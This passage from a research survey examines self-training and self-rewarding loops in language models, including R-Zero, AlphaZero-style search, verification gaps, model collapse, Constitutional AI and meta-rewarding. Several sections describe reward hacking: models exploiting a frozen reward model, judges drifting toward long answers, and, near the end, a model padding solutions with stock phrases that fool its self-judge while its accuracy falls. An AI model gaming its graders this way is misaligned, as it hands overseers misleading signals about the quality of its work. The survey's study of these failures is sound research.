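They attribute R-Zero's decline to repetition. R-Zero penalizes similarly worded questions only within a single batch, so the proposer can reuse questions from the previous round or restate a problem about chickens and rabbits as one about cars and wheels. A language model judged 71% of R-Zero's new questions equivalent to earlier ones, and this share later rose to 84%.

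R-Diverse keeps a memory of all earlier questions and penalises the proposer for writing similar ones. To compare the underlying problems rather than their wording, it translates each question into a short program and measures how similar the programs are. It also mixes some old questions into the solver's training. The share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%. Removing the memory penalty lowered the 4B model's final accuracy by 3.0 points, and removing the program comparison lowered it by 2.1.

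Li and colleagues call the return to earlier questions "mode cycling". In a game-theoretic cycle, the solver would forget one kind of problem while learning another, so the proposer could earn rewards by returning to the first kind. The repetition figures do not show this, because a proposer that writes fewer and fewer kinds of question would produce the same rise. Repetition would also rise somewhat even if the proposer never changed, since each round adds old questions that a new one might match. R-Diverse's falling share of repeated questions is therefore stronger evidence of improvement than R-Zero's rising share is of a problem.

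A better test is to give every version of the solver the questions from every round. Li and colleagues did this for R-Diverse, using GPT-4o's answers as the answer key. The solver's success rate on the first round's questions rose from 47.5% to 60.5% over five rounds, so it was not forgetting. The same test on R-Zero would be more informative, because R-Zero is the system that declined. Until someone runs it, "repetition" describes the evidence better than "cycling".

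Self-training without a proposer can also stop helping after a few rounds. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained two Qwen mathematics models on labels the models had generated and selected themselves. By the third round, average scores had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 for the 1.5B model and from 45.3 to 50.6 for the 7B model. Further rounds added little or lowered the scores, which the researchers attribute to accumulating label errors.

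### How much comes from the base model

Most of these experiments use Qwen models, and Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen models improved even with rewards unrelated to correctness. An improvement in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the vote supplied useful information. The Llama results from Zhang and colleagues and from Wilson and colleagues help, but Wilson and colleagues measured only the direction of the first update, not a whole training run.

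He and colleagues compared the two families directly. With majority labels on DAPO, a base Llama model's rewards became almost entirely wrong by step 40, while a base Qwen model lasted until about step 200. Prior training on worked examples delayed the collapse in Llama. A Qwen model previously trained on reasoning examples kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Across seven models from three families, those that took longer to collapse tended to gain more from training with correct labels, so time to collapse may be a useful measure of a base model's quality.

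Some of the early gain may also come from formatting. He et al. cite an explanation in which the model first learns to format its answers as the grader expects, and later loses the hesitant, transitional words that help it reason. They doubt the second part because the basic models in their comparison started with more varied output and still did worse. A control run that rewarded any properly formatted answer would show how much of the early gain comes from the vote.

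### Votes from several models

If a model's most common answer is wrong, pooling its answers with another model's might correct the label. Suppose the other model answers the second question in the example correctly 60% of the time and gives that same wrong answer 20% of the time. In an equal mix of the two models' responses, 45% give the right answer and 35% give the wrong one, so the label becomes correct. This works only if the models make different mistakes, and models trained on similar text may well make the same ones.

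He et al. describe RLCCF, which pools several models and gives more weight to models whose own responses agree with one another. They did not test it, so their results do not show whether it avoids collapse. The weighting is risky because a model that had collapsed to answering "1" every time would agree with itself perfectly and receive the largest possible weight.

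## Where new ability can come from in a closed loop

Pooling answers from two models can give each of them something it lacks. A single model that trains only on its own output has no such source, and a short proof shows that it can't gain new information about the world. It can still gain ability, because the proof doesn't account for the computation needed to use the information a model already has. AlphaZero, for example, started with only the rules of chess and became stronger than any human.

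### Information and computation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, give the proof for a general self-training loop. Let X be something we want the model to know, such as the dates of a list of treaties, and let Pₜ be the model after round t. The model generates data, trains on it and becomes Pₜ₊₁. If neither step consults X, a standard theorem called the *data-processing inequality* gives

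$$I(P_{t+1};X) \le I(P_t;X)$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed can write a million essays about it and still not know. A document or a correct label would break the assumption, because it carries information about X from outside.

The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a program that contains the rules already has all the information needed to identify those moves. But working them out from the rules would take far more computing power than anyone has. AlphaZero therefore needed a way to turn computation into better moves and to store what it found.

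Its search does the first job. For a position s, the network gives each legal move a a probability P(s, a) and estimates the result of the game. During training, the search then explores 800 lines of play before each move. At every step of a line it follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q is the average result of the lines that went through the move, N is the number of those lines, and c controls how much the search explores. The formula favours moves that have turned out well and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. Each line stops at a new position, which the network evaluates, or at the end of the game, where the rules give the exact result.

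Suppose the network assigns a 5% probability to a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate two moves later. Once a few lines reach the checkmate, the sacrifice's average value rises and the search starts most of its remaining lines with it. If 700 of the 800 lines begin with the sacrifice, training moves the network's probability for it from 5% towards 88%. Training also moves the network's estimate of the position towards the game's result. The next search starts with a better network and can look further ahead, so accurate judgement spreads backwards from finished games to earlier positions.

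A network can improve by copying the results of its own search as long as the search plays better than the network alone. In DeepMind's tests, the final AlphaGo Zero network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, and that difference is what the network can learn from. However, search can't correct every error. KataGo had trouble with rings of stones even when it used search.

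### Recognising a better answer

Most language models can't search a maths problem the way AlphaZero searches a game, because they have no rules for judging whether a line of reasoning is going well. They can still use extra computation by writing many answers and keeping those that pass their own checks. Song, Zhang and colleagues measured how much this helps in *Mind the Gap* (2024).

Let f(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and let J(f) be its average accuracy. A verifier g gives each answer a weight w, which in the simplest case is 1 to keep it and 0 to discard it. Filtering produces a new distribution of answers, and the *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy it gains:

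$$f_w(y\mid x) \propto f(y\mid x)\,w_g(x,y), \qquad \mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f_w) - J(f)$$

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Suppose it answers correctly 40% of the time, and its check accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Half of all answers pass, and 64% of those are correct, so the gap is 64 minus 40, or 24 percentage points. If the check accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however many answers it inspected. The *relative gap* divides each question's gain by the most it could have gained. Here that maximum is 60 points, so the relative gap is 24/60, or 40%.

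Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per question and one check per answer. In some checks the model labelled an answer correct or incorrect, in some it reasoned first and then gave a score, and in others it compared answers in a knockout tournament. On two mathematics benchmarks, the smallest models had no positive gap with almost all of the methods, although one of the paper's tables lists a gap of 3.4 points for a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters. When the model reasoned before scoring, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, because a better model makes fewer errors, and those are harder to spot.

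The task mattered as much as the model. The table shows results in percentage points for three Qwen2 models on trivia questions and on Sudoku puzzles with a four-by-four grid:

| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 7B | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

The trivia results fit the data-processing argument. A model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either, so checking adds almost nothing at any model size. Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, and the largest model nearly tripled its accuracy by filtering its answers. The smaller models could not check answers reliably. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size needed for a useful check has probably fallen.

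The gap also shrinks quickly. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen1.5 models on answers that had passed the models' own checks, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It shrank at similar rates in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

The example above suggests why. If the check made new random mistakes each time, a second round would raise accuracy from 64% to 83%. But if it always accepts certain kinds of wrong answer and rejects certain kinds of right one, then after one round the model writes only answers of the accepted kinds. The check accepts all of them, so accuracy stays at 64%. The model also no longer writes the correct answers that the check rejected. Real checks are probably somewhere between these extremes.

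Some of the apparent improvement in such experiments comes from formatting rather than better reasoning. After the first round, the 7B and 14B models were more accurate than the filtered answers they had trained on. Song and colleagues traced the extra gain to the models learning to write answers in the form the grader expected.

### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account of successful self-training as *sharpening*, which means moving probability towards the responses that the model itself rates most highly. Sharpening makes existing knowledge easier to use without adding information, much as AlphaZero's training stores the result of a search.

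Their main theoretical case uses the probability of the whole response as the rating. This can help even though a model already tends to write probable responses, because it writes one token at a time and the most probable first token need not begin the most probable response. Suppose the model starts with A 60% of the time and B 40%. After A it has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete response has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, which gives that response 36%. A model that always picks the most likely next token starts with A and never writes the most probable response. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, even when it is extremely hard to find the most probable one among all possible responses.

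Huang and colleagues study two ways to train towards it. One samples several responses, keeps the most probable and fine-tunes on that. The other uses reinforcement learning with the log-probability as the reward and a penalty of strength β for leaving the starting model. Its ideal result is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, this squares each probability and rescales, so a response that was 6 times as likely as another becomes 36 times as likely.

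The sampling method needs *coverage*, which means the starting model must already give good responses a reasonable probability. If the best response has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a batch of 50 samples will contain it about 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, methods that only draw samples from the starting model in the standard way cannot avoid this dependence. Reinforcement learning can avoid it by exploring deliberately.

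In their experiments across seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 responses often beat choosing token by token as usual, and training could build some of that gain into the model. But the method depends on probable responses tending to be correct. If a model assigns the highest probability to a wrong answer, training will make that answer more probable still, as in the majority-vote runs where the model ended up giving the same answer to every question.

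### A formula for the ceiling

If a gap drives improvement, the size of the gap might predict where improvement stops. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned this idea into a pair of equations. They measure ability by uncertainty, the average negative log-probability that a model gives its responses, so lower is better. Uₛ is the uncertainty of an ordinary response. Uᵥ is the uncertainty of the response the model selects from several after grading them. With G = Uₛ − Uᵥ,

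$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha\,(kG-b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta\,(kG-b), \qquad \alpha>\beta$$

The solver improves faster than the verifier, so the gap shrinks exponentially to b/k and both curves level off. The solver's final uncertainty is

$$U_{s,\infty} = U_{s,0} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G_0-\frac{b}{k}\right)$$

Suppose the solver starts at 10 and the verifier at 6, with α = 3, β = 1 and b = 0. Both end at 4. The solver finishes better than the verifier started because training the solver also improves the verifier. If β were zero, the solver could improve only to 6, the verifier's starting level.

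In the formula, a better verifier lowers the final uncertainty, which is plausible. But if the verifier still starts at 6 and the solver starts at 12, both end at 3, so the worse solver finishes with the better result. That is hard to believe, so the equations are probably better for describing one run than for comparing runs.

Sun and colleagues followed several small models through ten epochs of self-training, and for Phi-4-mini the exponential curves explained over 90% of the variation in uncertainty. Many other curves that fall and level off would fit ten points that well. Accuracy also rose, from 30.3% to 45.1% on the MATH training questions. In general, though, a ceiling on certainty is weak evidence about accuracy, since the models that learned to answer "1" to everything had become almost perfectly certain.

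The framework also predicts that a fixed amount of outside data should help about equally whenever it arrives. The researchers tested this by replacing some self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. Phi-4-mini scored between 45.8% and 46.6% on MATH whether they added these answers in the first epoch, in the eighth, or evenly across epochs. Llama-3.2-3B finished 2.2 points higher when they added the answers early rather than late, a small difference but not clearly zero. On easier school-level problems, the outside answers slightly lowered Llama's score.

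### Training without selection

A model that trains on its own text without any selection has no gap to exploit. If it trains on a faithful sample of its output, the average update is zero, since

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The model then changes only through sampling noise, which tends to remove rare content. If a fact appears once in a million sentences, a sample of a million will miss it 37% of the time. A model fitted only to that sample could lose the fact, and later samples from it would not bring it back. This decline over repeated rounds is called *model collapse*. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that stabilised the process by adding real data to each round or keeping the old data.

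Early demonstrations mostly used small models. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, each model wrote a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. Depending on how the generated text began, the smaller model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the larger model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Both models also became worse at predicting their original training data.

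The losses were small, but every version declined. As a control, the researchers trained the same models on a billion tokens from a curated corpus of real text. The 7B model improved to 60.6 and the 13B model stayed at 65.3, so the training procedure alone doesn't explain the decline.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that self-improvement probably succeeds elsewhere because people design data pipelines that bring in outside intelligence. This goes somewhat further than their evidence. They tried selecting text that the model found easy, moderately hard or very hard to predict, and saw no gain. But predictability is a poor guide to quality, and Song and colleagues' larger models could improve their maths by checking whether answers were correct. The selection criterion seems to matter more than whether a loop uses selection at all.

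### What a limited learner can learn

Checking answers helps only if the problems have something to teach. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that a loop needs to produce more *learnable information* from one round to the next. Their definition, which builds on earlier work on a quantity called *epiplexity*, allows for limited computation. Among all models within a given budget of size and computing, find the one that minimises

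$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where |P| is the number of bits needed to describe the model and the other term is how badly it predicts the data X. The learnable information is the |P| of the best model, and what that model still can't predict counts as noise. A file of zeros has little of either, while a file of coin flips is all noise. Games between strong chess programs contain a great deal to learn, even though a short program could in principle generate them.

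This definition explains how a model can set itself problems it can't yet solve. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and multiplying two large primes is thought to be an example. A proposer can pick the primes, multiply them and ask for the factors, so it knows the answer to a problem it couldn't solve itself. The primes and their product contain the same information for a reader with unlimited computing, but a reader with limited computing finds it easy to predict the product from the primes and hard to do the reverse. Absolute Zero's input-finding task relies on a milder version of this asymmetry.

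A true one-way function would make a poor teacher, however. No feasible learner could find the pattern, so the answers would look random. Liu and colleagues recognise this and want problems whose difficulty matches the current solver, which leads to their three conditions for sustained improvement:

- **Asymmetric co-evolution:** The proposer and verifier have to improve when the solver does, or their problems and feedback become too easy to teach it anything.
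- **Capacity growth:** The model needs more parameters or longer reasoning as the material becomes richer.
- **Proactive information seeking:** The loop has to look for outside documents that suit the model's current weaknesses, since its own weights hold a finite amount of information.

These are sensible design goals, but the paper doesn't prove that a loop needs all of them. AlphaZero is a counterexample in a narrow domain, since it became superhuman with a network of fixed size and no outside documents. The information condition is much more convincing for questions about the world, where computation can't supply a missing fact.

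Liu and colleagues tested parts of the idea on the three task types from Absolute Zero. To estimate learnable information, they trained a model on the generated problems and added up how much worse it predicted each token when first shown it than after training. Stronger proposers wrote problems with more learnable information. Of the three tasks, writing a program from examples had the most. As solvers got larger, the estimate for the same data rose and then fell, which the researchers attribute to memorising.

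They then let a model continue playing against itself. Learnable information fluctuated sharply from round to round without rising steadily, the solver got worse, and the proposer's problems collapsed into a few patterns. This fits the theory, but one small setup can't show that the missing information caused the decline. The researchers call the experiments diagnostic and point out that learnable material may be useless for the task. The "or" theorems that a proposer wrote without a Guide had the same problem.

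### Measuring what each round adds

Wang and colleagues propose a cheaper measure. After each round, they fit a small language model with 160 million parameters to the questions and answers from that round. They then use it to score the next round's data, and define the gain as

$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1})$$

where D is a round's data and ℓ̄ is the small model's average prediction error per token. If the new data follows the same patterns as the old, the two errors are equal and the gain is zero.

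In their main 15-round run with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gain reached zero at round 3 and accuracy on held-out maths questions peaked at round 4. The researchers date the start of the decline to round 9, although accuracy had already fallen from 43.0% to 38.3% by round 8. The measure looks like an early warning, but the paper is inconsistent about which method the run used. It introduces the run as R-Zero, which takes its labels from a majority vote, but elsewhere describes it as a simpler loop that checks answers against known correct ones. A separate R-Zero run in the same paper peaked at round 9.

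The warning was more reliable than those particular dates. In all six methods tested, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before the peak. With a Llama model and in a programming task, it did so one round before the peak. Stopping after two consecutive low rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3% across the six methods, compared with 39.0% at round 15. Stopping by accuracy on labelled questions gave 47.0%, so the measure's advantage is that it needs no labels.

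The measure would probably fail in some loops. It compares each round only with the one before, so a proposer that alternated between two sets of questions would show a high gain every round without adding anything new. Rating each player only against its predecessor hides cycles in the same way. Random text would also raise the gain, because the small model couldn't predict it. But a model that practises a fixed set of problems can keep improving while its data hardly changes. In one test, the loop switched from maths to programming while the small model stayed fitted to the maths data, and the warning came two rounds after the peak.

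### New ability or better use of old ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably. The usual evidence is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. If training only makes old abilities more reliable, the trained model should score higher than the original at small k but lose its advantage at large k, where the original has many chances to find a rare solution.

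Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yang Yue and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning with checked answers mainly strengthens solutions the base model can already produce. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern in self-training, where pass@k rose over the rounds for small k and fell for large k.

Wang and colleagues' main run looks different:

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
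|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 (peak) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

After round 4 the model lost both variety and reliability, whereas sharpening should reduce variety but increase reliability. The early rise in pass@8 is too small to count as evidence of new ability, given only 500 problems and eight attempts at each.

The best contrary evidence in this literature comes from theorem proving. Self-Guided Self-Play proved some theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning had failed to prove in more than a thousand attempts at each. The comparison favoured self-play, but Lean checked every proof, which rules out lucky guesses.

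Guessing is a serious problem in other tests. Answers in the American AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. A high pass@1,024 on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve them.

The dispute also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a certain proof, and training raises it to 1%. With a thousand attempts, the model would almost never find the proof before training and almost always find it afterwards. With ten million attempts, both models would almost certainly succeed. If ability means success given unlimited attempts, then AlphaZero learned nothing from training, because a player that moves at random could eventually produce any game AlphaZero plays.

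Sharpening can also produce what looks like a new ability. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Practice on easier problems might raise its accuracy on each step to 90%, and it would then complete the whole solution about 35% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a question of definition, but the trained model can do something that was previously impractical. It still can't supply a fact that was never in its training data.

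### Starting from random weights

Experiments on pretrained models are hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly what the models already contain. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* by starting two small networks from random weights. A generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language, a computer runs them, and a learner tries to predict the output one byte at a time. The learner never trains on natural data such as text or images.

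The generator needs a reward that favors useful programs. Cowsik and colleagues reward a program when learning from its output would change the learner along the same line as the learner's recent progress, measured from the halfway point of the run so far. Output the learner has mastered produces almost no change, and noise should push it in unrelated directions, so both get little reward. Rewarding difficulty would fail, because a program can make its output arbitrarily hard to predict by adding random bytes. They chose this reward after trying several at small scale. To prevent forgetting, each round also includes successful programs from earlier rounds, much as fictitious play keeps old opponents.

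The learner gradually became better at predicting web text, images, speech, music and DNA. For each kind of data, the researchers fitted its error to a curve in the amount of computing C:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b}$$

For text, b was 0.123, which means that ten times as much compute removes about a quarter of the error above the floor E. Published values for models trained on real text range from 0.048 to 0.099. The higher exponent doesn't make self-play the better way to learn text, because self-play has a higher floor (it can't learn vocabulary or facts) and the exponents come from models of very different sizes.

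Two comparisons suggest that self-play itself caused much of the progress. First, a learner trained on random programs from the same language improved far more slowly. The generator had found programs for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while a sample of 164 million random programs contained none. Second, the researchers trained fresh learners on programs from different stages of the run, and those trained on programs from later stages predicted natural data better. The generator's output had therefore become more useful to other learners as well as to its partner.

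Cowsik and colleagues explain the transfer by separating *universal structure*, such as copying, repetition and nesting, from *contingent information*, such as the spelling of a word or the date of a treaty. Computation can produce universal structure but not contingent information. The learner could reverse strings and look up paired items from examples in its input without having trained on either task. Training on artificial grammars designed to resemble language transferred better to text and code than self-play did, but worse to images and sound.

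The experiment was limited to models with fewer than 25 million parameters. The researchers chose training settings using prediction error on web text and DNA, so some information about natural data did enter the process. They also tested self-play as preparation for ordinary training. Not counting the self-play itself, a model that started from self-play needed 320 million tokens of real audio to finish training, while one that started from random weights needed 496 million. Most of its advantage in accuracy had disappeared by the end of training.

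## Self-critique and self-rewarding in alignment training

A model can't work out what people want from an assistant by computation alone, because this information is contingent, like the spelling of a word. Alignment training, which tries to make a model helpful, honest and safe, usually gets this information through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) warn that these comparisons may stop being informative as models approach human ability. Several methods therefore let a model judge its own answers.

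### Critique and revision against written principles

Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces human labels about harm with a short list of written principles:

1. The model answers a prompt that someone wrote to provoke a harmful reply.
2. It criticises its answer in the light of one of the principles and rewrites it, usually several times.
3. The original pretrained model trains on the final revisions.
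4. The resulting model writes two answers to each prompt, and a language model picks the one that fits a principle better.
5. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the model against it.

People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the reward model is also separate from the model it trains and stays fixed. Its errors therefore can't grow during training, but the model being trained can learn to exploit them. Bai and colleagues saw this when they trained for too long. Some models became overly harsh, and others told users they were valid, valued and cared for in most replies to provocative prompts.

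Anthropic's current constitution is much longer and mostly explains its reasons instead of listing standalone principles. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic uses the text at several stages of training, and Claude models use it to write example conversations and rank possible responses. Humans now provide more guidance than in 2022, but a model still has to interpret it.

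### One model that answers and scores

Yuan and colleagues removed the separate reward model. They trained Llama 2 70B, a Meta model, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. Each later round works as follows:

1. A fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer from 0 to 5, adding points for qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity. It does this three times and averages the scores.
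4. The best and worst answers form a training pair, unless their scores are equal.

The model then trains on the pairs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer to prompt x, y⁻ is the rejected one, π_ref is the model before the update, σ is the logistic function and β controls how close the model stays to π_ref. The loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It uses only which answer the judge preferred, not by how much, so a pair the judge could barely separate counts as much as an obvious one.

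The first column below is the model after training on the human examples only:

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answers scored 5 that people ranked best | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

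In 2024 the model's judging improved along with its answers, although the training added no new grading examples. But the win rates were based on GPT-4's judgements, and AI judges tend to favour long answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. They also graded answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote which, and their judgements agreed with GPT-4's. Win rates on mathematics and logic hardly improved, which they took as a sign that the model was making better use of knowledge it already had.

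The loop also relied on judgments from outside the model. The researchers kept a grading example only if its scores agreed with human rankings, and they used Claude 2, an Anthropic model, to decide when to stop each round. They expected the improvement to level off.

*Meta-rewarding* trains the judge as well. The model writes several judgments of the same answer, then compares them in pairs as a "meta-judge". The best and worst judgments become another DPO pair. The reason for training the judge, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), is that a judge that stops improving gives less and less useful feedback and invites reward hacking. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the method raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on the same benchmark from 22.9% to 39.4%. The judge also agreed more closely with people and with stronger AI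 judges. The method needed an added rule against long answers to prevent what the paper calls a length explosion. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) instead addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual reasoning steps.

Later tests of the original method gave mixed results. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds on safety questions, with GPT-5 as the outside grader. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 89.9% good answers to 92.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. The two models answered almost equally well at the start, but the 8B model's judgments of its own answers matched GPT-5's 85% of the time, compared with 72% for the 3B model. Size alone doesn't decide the outcome, since a newer 4B Qwen model finished above 96%.

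### Why drift is more likely than cycling

In rock-paper-scissors, each player gains by countering the other. In a self-rewarding model, the answerer gains by satisfying the judge, and the judge gains nothing by being hard to satisfy. A toy model shows the difference this makes. Let f be the amount of some useless feature in the answers, such as padding, and let b be the judge's bias towards it. Training increases f in proportion to b, and the bias may respond to what the model has learned to write:

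$$\frac{df}{dt}=b,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=k\,f$$

- **k = 0:** The judge is frozen, and padding grows at a steady rate.
- **k > 0:** Learning to write padded answers makes the judge favour padding more, so both grow exponentially.
- **k < 0:** The judge turns against whatever has become common, as an opponent would. The quantity b² + |k|f² stays constant, so f and b travel around a closed loop forever.

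Nothing in ordinary self-rewarding would make k negative, and a positive k is plausible because the same weights are used for answering and judging. Zhu and colleagues analyse a single small update and show that its effect on the judge depends on whether the gradients for answering and judging point in similar directions. If they do, an update that improves answering also improves judging, which would explain the gains in the good runs. If wrong labels turn the update against the judging gradient, the judge gets worse and then produces more wrong labels. The analysis covers only one update, so it doesn't prove that the damage compounds.

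Penalizing the model for moving away from a reference model changes the first equation to df/dt = b − λf. With a frozen judge, padding levels off at b/λ. But if k is positive and nothing limits how the judge changes, no value of λ is large enough to stop padding from growing. In practice the penalty also limits changes in the judge, because the judge and the model being trained share weights. However, iterative DPO normally resets the reference every round, so the small changes allowed in each round can add up.

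Researchers could tell drift from cycling by saving every version of the model and having each one judge the answers of all the others, with an outside grader as a check. If the model is drifting, later judges should score later answers highest while the outside grades level off or fall. If it is cycling, some late judge should again favour an early version's answers, and features such as length should rise and fall.

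The available evidence points to drift. In the 2024 experiment, answers got longer every round. When Zhu and colleagues manipulated the training prompts to mislead the judge and continued training for six rounds, answer quality and the judge's accuracy kept falling. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, likewise concludes that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots. However, six rounds could be too few to reveal a slow cycle, and a judge that compares answers in pairs, instead of scoring them one at a time, can have cyclic preferences.

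### What the judge gets wrong

Judges give many answers the same score. Yuan and colleagues found that a large share of answers received a 4 out of 5, so they discarded some of those examples to keep the judge from learning to give every answer a 4. In the meta-rewarding experiments, scores moved towards the maximum during training, partly because the judge's scoring became more lenient, and further improvements became hard to detect.

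Bunched scores waste data and can also add random preferences to the training set. Suppose a judge gives a 4 to 90% of answers and a 5 to the rest, at random. With one score per answer, all four answers to a prompt tie about 66% of the time, and the method discards those prompts. Averaging three scores per answer breaks most of the ties, so about 71% of prompts now produce a training pair, but the preference in every pair is random. DPO treats these pairs like any others. If the judge also slightly favours longer answers, length will determine the preference in many of the close cases.

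*Self-preference*, a model's tendency to overrate its own writing, affects a self-rewarding loop less directly. All the candidates come from the same model, so an equal bonus for each would cancel out. A bias does harm if it favours some of the model's answers over others. Koki Wataoka and colleagues found in 2024 that AI judges overrate text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. In a closed loop, that would reward the model's most typical answers and make them even more typical.

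This is close to the reward in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical defence of the loop that scores an answer by its log-probability under the current model. Training on that score is the sharpening process from the previous section. The defence applies to log-probability scores, but a written verdict can have biases that a log-probability doesn't, such as favouring confident claims.

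Critique and revision also depend on a model finding its own mistakes. Jie Huang and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). When they asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school math problems without outside feedback, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. They pointed out that some earlier studies reporting successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

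The title no longer describes what models can do, since current reasoning models routinely catch and fix errors before they answer. But they learned this largely from training on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1, for example, began to re-examine its own steps in 2025 while training on rewards for correct results. The finding that self-correction needs an outside signal has therefore held up better than the claim about ability, though the signal now comes during training. The 2023 result also concerned reasoning, and it is weaker evidence about revising for harmlessness, because noticing that a reply is rude or contains dangerous instructions is probably easier than finding a mistake in a proof.

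### Accuracy falls while reward rises

Mathematics allows a direct test of self-judgment because researchers can hide the correct answers from the model and use them to measure the results. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems. After each solution, the same model was given the problem and solution and asked, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

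Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as in a run with true answers. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions had become formulaic, with repeated final answers and empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The model had learned wording that made a "Yes" more likely whether or not the solution was right.

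Averaging the verdicts of four models, three of them frozen, made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the same tricks worked on most of the judges.

Showing the judge some correct answers worked much better. When Rentschler and Roberts did this before the verdict on a random 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. The answerer had no information about which problems these were, so it could not limit answers that fool the judge to the other problems.

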